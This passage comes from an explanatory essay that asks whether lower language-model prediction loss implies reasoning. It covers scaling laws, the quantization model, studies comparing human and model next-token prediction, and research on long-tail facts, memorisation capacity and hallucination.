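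Gwern used an earlier formula with no floor, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as computing power grows, which cannot be right for text with any entropy. He calculated a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 against about 3.3 for GPT-2 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss. But the GPT-3 figure is in nats, while the GPT-2 figure is in bits, because he calculated it as the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. The correction arguably helps his case, because it means GPT-3 gained its new abilities from a smaller reduction in loss than he thought.

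### How separate skills could add up to a smooth curve

The scaling law describes how the loss falls but doesn't explain why. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that starts from something close to premise 1. They write that a model must know a lot of physics to predict a conversation between two physicists, and must be able to add to continue "2534 + 7261 =".

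"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" supposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful pieces first. If we rank the pieces by how often they help, the fraction of tokens that need piece number *k* follows a power law, proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1). With α = 0.4, the tenth piece is needed 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often.

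Now suppose that learning a piece lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the tokens that need it. After a model has learned the first *n* pieces, its average loss is:

loss = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (share of tokens that need a piece beyond number *n*)

The frequencies of all the later pieces add up to a share roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many pieces, so its loss above *a* falls in proportion to 1/N^α, the same form as the size term in the scaling law. The curve looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

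Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that this could happen in a real network. Each input was a string of 0s and 1s. One part of the string specified which of 500 subtasks to do, and each subtask was to decide whether the sum of three particular digits, out of another 100, was odd or even. From the first subtask to the last, they became rarer according to the power law. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all of them fell smoothly. This order also explains why training slows down, since each later skill takes longer to learn and reduces the average loss by less.

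Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text, on about 10 million tokens of real text. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each. A minority of very badly predicted tokens therefore accounts for much of the loss, as we would expect from premise 2.

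But these measurements include all of the error, while premise 2 is only about the avoidable part. A token can have a loss of 8 bits just because a blogger mentions a friend's name.

On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts a single sudden drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta at once. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might explain the results more simply, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

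They also tried to find the quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated how the training program would change the smallest Pythia model's parameters, then grouped together the tokens that called for similar changes. Many of the groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank in size with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory and the models' measured losses implied −1.08. They put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with −1.08, but also with many other values, including the −1.35 implied by the C4 fit's exponent of 0.353. They had chosen tokens that a very small model already predicted almost perfectly, so the groups are little guide to the skills that larger models still lack.

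### Where the theory stands in 2026

Researchers still build on the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* uses it to argue that models with more expressive designs should improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a new scaling law from it, in which the number of parameters and the amount of text together determine how many skills a model learns. The original version treated them as separate limits, which Michaud and colleagues had listed as a weakness because in practice larger models also learn more from the same text.

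One of the original predictions fits the evidence poorly. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the loss should fall more slowly with extra text (exponent β) than with extra parameters (exponent α). For α = 0.353, the theory predicts a β of 0.26. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the main empirical finding of the Chinchilla work as α and β being approximately equal. Two of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods imply equal or nearly equal exponents. The third puts β at about 85% of α, so β is lower, as the theory predicts, but by less than it predicts.

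Some explanations of the scaling laws don't involve skills. Yizhou Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, argues that a language model has to represent many more features than it has room to keep apart, so the features interfere with one another. A wider model has less interference and so a lower loss, while extra layers help mainly by averaging out errors. This resembles nostalgebraist's view that larger models mostly "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have. If Liu's explanation accounts for most of the loss, a falling curve could mean that a model is doing the same things more accurately, and would not be evidence that it had learned to do anything new.

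### Lower loss and test scores

If small reductions in loss bring new abilities, test scores should rise as the loss falls. Chinchilla can be compared fairly directly with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, because both took the same amount of computing power to train. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. It had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference in loss of only about 0.11 bits, but the differences in their test scores were much easier to see.

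| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions with 64 examples | 28% | 35.5% |

Chinchilla scored higher on MMLU than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach more than a year later, in June 2023. These results suggest that small improvements in loss can make a practical difference. But DeepMind also changed the mix of training text, the method of updating the parameters and the way text is split into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some of the test passages, which would make its loss look better than it should.

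Chinchilla had a lower average loss than Gopher and higher average scores, but it was not reliably better at formal reasoning. It did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, two of which were college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks, two of which covered mathematical induction and logical arguments. Each of these tests is small enough for chance to affect the result, and both models are now very old. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect if most of the reduction in loss had come from facts and reading skills.

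The way a test is scored can make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model has to produce all four digits of a sum and gets each one right half the time. It answers about 6% of sums correctly. If it improves to 90% per digit, it answers about 66% correctly, while its loss on each digit falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits. Loss could therefore improve steadily with model size while the test score shot up. Michaud and colleagues give a different explanation, which also allows for real jumps. In their account, performance on a task improves gradually if the skills it needs are spread widely through the order of learning, and suddenly if it needs only one skill or several with similar frequencies. They add that researchers could forecast an ability if they knew how often it helps to predict the training text.

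### Whether the sliver is too thin

One objection is that the abilities people care about account for only a tiny part of the loss. This can mean that each ability reduces the loss very little, or that all of them together do. A model can still learn a skill that reduces the loss very little, such as the one that comes up once in a million characters. Whether all the abilities together reduce it very little depends on how quickly their frequencies drop from the most common to the rarest.

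The quantization model gives a rough range. Skills that each come up less than once in a million characters would together account for about 45% of the loss that learning could remove if the exponent is 0.083, as in the Pythia models, and about 4% if it is 0.353, as in the C4 fit. The Pythia exponent is close to one that earlier researchers got from a curve without a floor, and leaving out the floor tends to make the exponent too small, so 45% is probably too high. But even 4% is far more than the undetectably small share that nostalgebraist imagined.

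None of this shows that the rare skills involve reasoning. Michaud and colleagues count both stored facts and algorithms as quanta, and in their model the order of learning depends only on how often each quantum is useful. As Gwern feared, a language model might learn an enormous number of birthdays, minor football results and usernames before it learned a moderately rare kind of inference.

However, developers can change the order. If they make specialised mathematical text a hundred times as common in the training set, a skill that came up once in a million characters comes up once in 10,000. The share of prediction error that the skill accounts for therefore depends on the training text. A model trained on such a mixture might learn to do the mathematics, but this would be weaker support for the original argument, which says that predicting ordinary writing is enough.

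A general procedure has another advantage over a list of facts, because it is useful as often as all the cases it handles combined. If a hundred kinds of problem each come up once in 100 million characters, a model that learns a separate trick for each must learn a hundred very rare skills. A single method that solves all of them is useful once in a million characters, so on the quantization model it should be learned much earlier than any of the tricks. This works only if training can find the single method before it settles on the separate tricks, and the theory assumes that the list of skills is given.

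## Human prediction as the yardstick

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern assumed that people predict text better than language models do, and that models are behind because they understand less. On that assumption, a model should have caught up with people when its loss reaches 0.7 bits per character, his figure for a human predictor. He has explained that he got this figure by rounding down from a range of published estimates, because he thought the experiments behind them underrate people. The lowest estimate in that range comes from Claude Shannon's guessing game.

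### Where the human figure comes from

To estimate the entropy of English, Shannon had people guess text one symbol at a time in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He used people because anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics. His texts had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In one version of the game, the player guessed each symbol until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In a passage about a motorcycle with no reverse gear, the player got 79 of 102 symbols on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

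The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. An identical twin of the player who knew how many guesses to make at each position would make the same guesses and recover every letter. Shannon could therefore estimate the entropy of the text from the counts. If *q*₁ is the share of symbols that took one guess, *q*₂ the share that took two, and so on, the entropy *F* lies between two bounds:

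Σ *i*(*qᵢ* − *qᵢ*₊₁) log₂ *i* ≤ *F* ≤ −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*

The counts give only a range for the entropy because texts with different entropies can produce the same counts. Suppose a player gets three quarters of the letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. If every letter is a choice between two, with probabilities of 75% and 25%, the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter. If half the letters are certain and the other half are even choices between two, it is 0.5 bits.

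Shannon took his main samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the player knew the previous 100 letters, 80% of first guesses were right, and the bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon never measured the player's own loss, because the player gave no probabilities. A player who gave each successive guess its average success rate as a probability would have a loss equal to the upper bound. To get close to 0.6, the player would also need to know which letters were certain, and the guess counts don't record that. Gwern's 0.7 is thus near the most favourable reading of the experiment.

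Shannon warned of considerable sampling error and noted that subjects usually scored worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out that the 1.3-bit figure was based on a single subject, and they repeated the experiment with a much larger group recruited online.

In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. A player who spreads the money evenly over all 27 symbols ends up with the same amount, equivalent to a prediction loss of 4.75 bits per symbol. A player who always puts everything on the right symbol multiplies the money by 27 each time, equivalent to a loss of zero. Betting therefore shows how confident people are as well as which symbol they think is most likely.

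*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) cites a figure of 1.25 bits from this method. Its gap of 0.2 bits between people and the best n-gram model apparently comes from subtracting that figure from the model's 1.46 bits. Collobert and colleagues wrote that entropy depends largely on the most frequent phrases, and they trained their network to rank pieces of text against each other instead of trying to close the gap. If we use Gwern's 0.7 in place of 1.25, the gap becomes nearly 0.8 bits, more than three times as wide. The amount of prediction error that supposedly reflects human understanding therefore depends heavily on which estimate we choose.

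Models may also have closed the gap long ago. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* mentions a 1996 model with a loss of 1.22 bits per character and places the uncertainty "in the human benchmark". Gwern's figure for GPT-3 is 1.73 nats (2.5 bits) per token, or about 0.62 bits per character at four characters per token, which is already below the human estimate of 0.7. These figures come from different texts, so they don't establish whether models or humans predict better.

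### People and models on the same text

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, revised for a journal in 2024), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had people and models predict the same web pages. An earlier, commonly cited comparison put perplexity at 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. But the human figure came from a study in which researchers asked people to rate how human sentences sounded, then extrapolated far beyond the weak models they had tested.

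In the first of two games, players saw the beginning of a random web page and guessed the tokens that followed one at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%. In an earlier study that used a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

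Some of the difference may have come from the tokens. People are not used to predicting pieces of words, and a player can think of the right word but still get the token wrong. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether it narrowed because players had struggled with partial words or because the filter removed many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate better than people do. They also checked whether the models might have seen the pages in training. On another collection of text, a 1.3-billion-parameter model was right 54.5% of the time on passages from its training data and 54.7% on new ones, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the result.

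To estimate people's loss, the researchers needed probabilities as well as guesses. Nobody could write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second game asked players to compare two at a time. One was the actual next token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players chose a probability that a given candidate was the real one. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a player thought one wrong token was twice as likely as the right one and the other wrong token equally likely. Relative to the right token, the three have weights of 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. The player must therefore give the right token a probability of 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. With *h*(*x*) for the player's probability of token *x* and *y* for the actual token, the general formula is:

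*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σₓ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

The full sum would take about 50,000 comparisons for every prediction, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated it from a few, using importance sampling. They drew the alternative tokens from GPT-2 small, divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 small gave to that token, and averaged the results. Likely tokens make up most of the sum, so it makes sense to sample them more often, and the division corrects for doing so. Players might have tried to spot which token a machine had chosen, but the scoring rule gave them the best expected score if they ignored this clue and reported how likely they thought each token was.

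The researchers collected 1,640 comparisons and found that people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game, because the comparisons covered only 120 contexts and the method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities. When the researchers tried the method on models whose loss they knew, it underestimated the loss by up to 0.5 bits, which would favour people. But each comparison offered only 11 answers, from 1% to 99%, and people are bad at judging whether something is 90% or 99% likely. A reader commenting on the original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, scored 747 points against 755 for GPT-2 small, and lost the most points by confusing probabilities like these.

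Fabien Roger, a co-author, later said that the original results were "slightly overstated" and that he had become less sure how people compare with GPT-2 small. He remained confident that people predict far worse than the smallest models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

### Whether the contest is fair to people

Another commenter on the post objected that the players were new to the game, while the models had trained on billions of tokens. Human brains may predict words very well during ordinary reading without making those predictions available for conscious guessing. The commenter argued that GPT-3 would also do badly if it had to play through a robot, looking at a screen and moving a mouse. It would be fairer, in the commenter's view, to infer how well people predict text from their other abilities. People were better than GPT-3 at reading, writing and mathematics,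 so their brains were probably at least as good at predicting text.

In reply to a similar criticism, the authors said they wanted to compare people and models on the quantity that training reduces, not on the quality of their writing. They accept in the paper that some people might beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. The experienced players are only weak evidence for this, because five hours is little practice. The games measure how well people predict when asked to, and their brains may predict better or worse than that while they read.

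People's skill at mathematics doesn't show that they are good at predicting text. That inference assumes the skill comes from being good at prediction, and whether prediction produces such abilities is the point in dispute. Someone else in the discussion replied that people probably do mathematics differently, so they could be better at it than GPT-3 while being worse at predicting internet text.

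### Better prediction from better memory

Models about the size of GPT-2 already predicted web text better than people did. But small models like GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people, and people still did better than language models on some mathematics tests at the time. A lower average loss than a person's therefore doesn't show that a model understands or reasons as well as a person, and reaching 0.7 bits would not have shown it either. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a model can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, but to predict well it must also estimate how often writers choose each of the others.

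Much of the models' advantage seems to come from memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) discusses experiments that time people as they read, by tracking their eyes or having them press a key to see each word. People read predictable words faster, so if a model predicts as they do, its loss should be higher on the words that slow them down. In early studies, models that predicted text more accurately also matched reading times better. In studies from about 2022 on, which used more powerful models, the relationship reversed. Many words are much more predictable to these models than to readers.

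Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which continues with "Tupelo". A model trained on trillions of words is likely to predict this, but many readers have never learned it or have forgotten it. Models also have near-perfect memory for earlier text in a passage. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict those words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered every word. Training a model on less text or limiting its access to earlier words often brings its predictions closer to those of readers. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as preliminary because few experiments have directly varied readers' knowledge or memory.

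Knowing facts like Elvis's birthplace can easily lower a model's loss by more than mistakes in understanding raise it. Suppose a name like this comes up once in 1,000 characters, and a model gives it a probability of 1/2 where a reader gives it 1/128. The model's loss on the name is 6 bits lower, or 0.006 bits per character. If a pronoun like the one in Gwern's sentence about Janelle comes up just as often, choosing randomly between "he" and "she" adds only 0.001 bits per character. A model that knew the names but guessed the pronouns would therefore have a lower loss than a reader who understood the pronouns but didn't know the names.

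### Whether people do better on the tokens that matter

Gwern came to see these results as a problem. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he asks why even tiny models like GPT-2 seem to be superhuman at prediction yet do much worse than people on benchmarks and in the real world. He writes that pretraining clearly works but that something is missing from "the simple story we tell" about it, a phrase he links to his own 2020 explanation. He also asks why and how people appear to be better at predicting the more important tokens. He tentatively proposes, though he rates the idea as unlikely, that human brains are very large networks that learn from little data in a way that makes them poor at memorising and good at generalising.

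If people do predict the important tokens better than models, much of the original argument still holds. Models would be ahead on average because they know more names and phrases, but behind where prediction requires reasoning, so further training could still reward them for learning to reason. A commenter on the 2022 post similarly suggested that people are better at following what a writer means but worse at guessing the exact choice and order of words, and that this guessing counts for more in the average.

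Little direct evidence supports this. The narrower gap on whole words fits it, but has other possible explanations. LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word depends on a long stretch of earlier text, seems more relevant. OpenAI gave human perplexity on it as about 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3 without worked examples, or a loss of at most about 1 bit for people and 1.6 bits for GPT-3. But OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it was probably an educated guess based on how the test was built.

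Oh and Linzen's examples count against any simple claim that people predict important tokens better than models do. In a long Russian novel with a large cast, a model can keep track of names that readers forget, and those names matter to the plot. Readers who don't know where Elvis was born still expect the name of a city, so they have understood the sentence and lack only the fact. The result therefore depends on which tokens count as important, and researchers would have to decide that before seeing whether people or models predict them better.

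A commenter on the 2022 post proposed taking a new, unpublished story and having people and models pick the real continuation of each passage from several plausible ones written by a model. The commenter expected people to do better at this than at guessing single tokens, because the choices would depend more on following the story. The test would be more informative if researchers marked in advance the places where the right choice depends on an inference from earlier events, then compared people with current models at those places and in the rest of the story.

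## The long tail: memorising rare cases or generalising to them

Language models owe much of their lead over human readers in predicting text to names, dates and other details, which they can memorise. Critics of machine learning have long argued that memorising cases must eventually fail, because unusual situations never run out. Gwern used this argument against them, concluding that a model which handles such situations must reason. Both sides assume that memory and partial rules are not enough for rare cases, which is true of only some of them.

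### The critics' case

The computer scientist Hector Levesque calls a set of events long-tailed if some of them are extremely rare individually but still matter overall. In Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an extract from his book, he imagines a trillion numbers with an average of 100,000. Nearly all are small, but a thousand are around 100 trillion each. Someone samples a billion numbers, happens to draw none of the huge ones, and confidently puts the average at 10,000. Levesque concludes that a system that learns only from samples may never encounter the rare events that make a big difference.

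His example is about a few cases with enormous consequences, whereas a single token has little effect on a language model's average loss. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one in a million, its loss on that token is about 20 bits, which is high but barely changes the average over a billion tokens. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still fail in a rare case that matters a great deal to the person using it.

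*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by Davis and Marcus, applies the idea to language. Anyone can understand the phrases "moldy blueberry soda" and "gymnasts writing novels", but Google found no instance of either in June 2015. A single book review contained at least eight three-word sequences, not counting proper names, that appeared nowhere else in Google's results. Davis and Marcus think the abundance of rare cases explains why AI programs often become mediocre quickly, by handling a few common categories, and then improve more and more slowly.

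Davis and Marcus suspect that common sense has a long tail too. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but few texts mention this and the robot will rarely need to know it. In a footnote, they add that an intelligent robot would presumably infer the rule when it needed it rather than have it stored. The AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and Rodney Brooks have made similar arguments about driving, where a car may meet something no engineer foresaw. Davis and Marcus still held their view when they looked back on the review in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*.

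### Three kinds of rare case

The usual mathematical model of a long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 items, the most common one accounts for about 9% of all occurrences, and the 10,000th for about one in 114,000. The 170 most common items, about 0.3% of the total, make up half of all occurrences, so a program that could handle only those items would be right half the time.

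The distribution describes how often things occur but not how they relate to one another, and this determines whether memory is enough. At least three kinds of case are rare:

- **Rare facts**, such as the birthday of a minor official. Nothing else in the text settles the answer.
- **Rare combinations of familiar parts**, such as "moldy blueberry soda" or a sum that nobody has written down. The parts and the way they combine settle the answer.
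- **New kinds of problem**, which need a method that no training text demonstrates.

Many questions require a model both to recall a rare fact and to reason from it. To answer whether an obscure medieval bishop ever used a telephone, a model needs to know roughly when he lived and infer that telephones came later. *CoLoTa* (2025) is a set of such questions, which apply common sense to obscure people and things. It describes itself as the first work to address how rare knowledge affects this sort of reasoning, as earlier tests had dealt with recalling facts. A wrong answer may come from a missing fact, a failed inference or both.

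### Facts that a model can only store

Feldman (2019) proves in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising can be the best strategy for rare facts. The proof concerns a program that learns to label items, such as photographs of birds. The items fall into many small groups, perhaps one species seen from one angle, and the program can't predict a group's label well until it has seen an example from that group. In a long-tailed training set of *n* items, many groups appear exactly once. Some are so rare that they will probably never come up again, so memorising them is useless. Others will come up again about once in every *n* cases, and memorising those helps.

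A single example gives the program no way to tell which sort of group it has met. To avoid missing the useful ones, it has to memorise them all. Feldman's main result gives the cost of not doing so:

error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ* × (expected number of once-seen examples the program gets wrong)

*τ* depends only on the distribution of frequencies and on *n*. For 50,000 examples from a Zipf distribution over 50,000 items, it is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples involve items that appear only once. With ten equally common labels, a program that doesn't fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate of about 15%. That 15% is also due to the tail, because about 17% of new cases involve items that never appeared in training, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten.

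Feldman calls an example's label memorised if the program gets it right after training on that example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. He cites indirect evidence from privacy research, where some training methods prevent a program from depending on any single example. In one comparison, such a method reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of images. But private training also adds random noise, so the loss of memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

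The theorem assumes that other examples don't reveal the missing labels. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for addition, where a program that has learned the rule needs no example of a particular sum. The theorem is also about labelling rather than predicting text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results carry over to more typical data.

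Language models depend on having seen facts in training to answer questions about them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is a rough measure of how often the training data stated the fact, because of 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

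Questions with few relevant documents might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

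Kandpal and colleagues also put a Wikipedia passage containing the answer into the prompt. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, most of all on the rare facts, so they could find the answer in a passage but had not stored it. Larger models recalled more rare facts, but the improvement with size was slow. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could see the relevant text, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵.

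A more recent test suggests that better training has done little to change this. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out from a rule or by other reasoning, and grouped them into seven levels of obscurity. They cover facts such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, parameter count explained about 91% of the variation in scores.

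Newer models had hardly more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They would have risen by 0.0129 a month if factual knowledge had improved as fast as performance on standard tests. Li concludes that developers can fit more skill into the same number of parameters but not more arbitrary facts. In one of his checks, Li dropped any question that a less capable reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong, which probably makes the link between size and score look stronger than it is.

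### Why facts seen once lead to errors

We can estimate how often a model will encounter facts that were missing from its training text by counting the facts that appear there only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, which goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the statements of birthdays in a training set are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the text didn't contain that birthday. So when the next birthday comes along, the chance that the model has never seen it is also about 20%.

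A model that has only been pretrained tends to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things happen in text. Writers usually state a birthday with confidence, so the model does the same, and for a birthday it has never seen there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, its error rate is at least:

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

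Here *s* is the share of training examples that are facts seen once, *N* is the number of examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* at 20% and *δ* at zero, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. A model can avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know", but then it no longer predicts what people wrote. The result therefore applies to pretrained models and not necessarily to finished assistants, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests still reward guessing.

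Birthdays that don't appear in the training text are a problem for the argument from prediction error. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the year has a loss of about 8.5 bits on each one. All of this loss counts as avoidable, because an ideal predictor would know the date, but nobody could deduce it from the training text by reasoning. A model can reduce its error on rare facts only by seeing them, so critics who say that the long tail demands reasoning are wrong about this part of it.

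The argument does not apply to all rare cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gives an earlier version of the result, finds no statistical reason why pretraining should cause such errors on systematic facts like arithmetic, where a model can learn something about other cases from one example.

### How much a model can store

Gwern's argument against memorisation relies on the assumption that a network eventually runs out of storage capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that capacity by training small models on random strings. The strings contained no patterns, so the models could improve their predictions only by storing the strings. As the training sets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

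A model can predict real text from general patterns as well as from memory, so the researchers had to separate the two. They compared each model with a larger one trained on far more text, and counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the smaller model predicted it better. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have seen the answer or calculated it, but if the larger model does equally well, the success doesn't count as memorisation. By this measure, models memorised their training text until they reached capacity. When trained on still more text, they memorised less of it and relied more on patterns that also held for new text.

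This supports Gwern's suggestion that having more data than it can store pushes a model to generalise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it could not have memorised more than a tiny part of the text. But "generalisation" here covers anything that helps predict new text from the same source, including spelling, grammar and the crude rules that critics complain about.

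The capacity figure also varies with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure to measure how many random labels its own small transformers could store, and got about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge when models saw each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

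BLOOM is 25 times larger than that, yet it failed on most trivia questions that had few relevant documents in its training data. So models probably get rare facts wrong mainly because the facts appear too few times in training, not because the models lack room to store them. Larger models still do better, perhaps because they need fewer examples to learn a fact.

### Sums that nobody has written down

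For arithmetic, we can calculate when there are too many combinations for a model to memorise. The 1,000 whole numbers of up to three digits form a million ordered pairs to add. The table below shows how many pairs there are for longer numbers and roughly how many parameters a model would need to store every answer at 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Digits in each number | Pairs to add | Parameters needed to store every sum |
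|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 3 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 million |
| 5 | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could have stored every three-digit sum in less than a fifty-thousandth of its capacity. Lack of space therefore didn't force it to learn a rule for adding such numbers, although it could only have memorised the sums if its training text contained them. A model could not store every ten-digit sum. Even if each of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 were a different ten-digit sum, the text would cover fewer than one in six million of them. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers must be using some rule.

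The rule can be an approximation of the full procedure for addition. Suppose a program adds each column of digits and decides whether to add a carried 1 by checking only the next column to the right. It makes a mistake only when the digits in that column add up to 9 and the column itself receives a carry, which happens about 5% of the time. With random ten-digit numbers, the program gets about 95% of digits and about 65% of whole sums right. It does this without memorising any sums, and nearly all the sums it gets right have never been written down.

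But for 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555, where the carry has to pass through every column, it gives 9,999,999,900 instead of 10,000,000,000. Altered problems can expose such a rule, and researchers have also looked for the rules models actually use.

Language offers similar shortcuts. Davis and Marcus found in 2015 that Google Translate picked the right German verb for "working" in "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working", because it had learned which words tend to appear near each other. But it translated "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working" as if the electrician were functioning properly. The nearby-word rule could translate many new sentences correctly, as long as the important words stayed close together.

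Memorisation can also help a model generalise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's work and argues that a model can combine the rare examples it has memorised in new ways. Similarly, someone who has learned an unusual word from one sentence can then understand it in others. So a model that has memorised the parts may still be able to handle a combination it hasn't seen.

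In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influenced the answers of two language models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For questions requiring simple mathematical reasoning, the influential documents tended to show how to solve problems of that type, and the same documents helped with many questions.

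This is good evidence that the models were not just looking up the answers to the mathematical questions. It fits the idea that a method is easier to learn than any single rare case because it is useful whenever any of the cases it covers comes up. However, a document that demonstrates a method could teach a model either the whole method or only a rule that often gives the same result.

Kalai and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between memorising and generalising. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. They attribute V3's mistakes to a poor model for the task rather than a missing fact. Answering correctly requires no extra stored facts about the word, because its spelling is in the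 question.

### What solving the tail would mean

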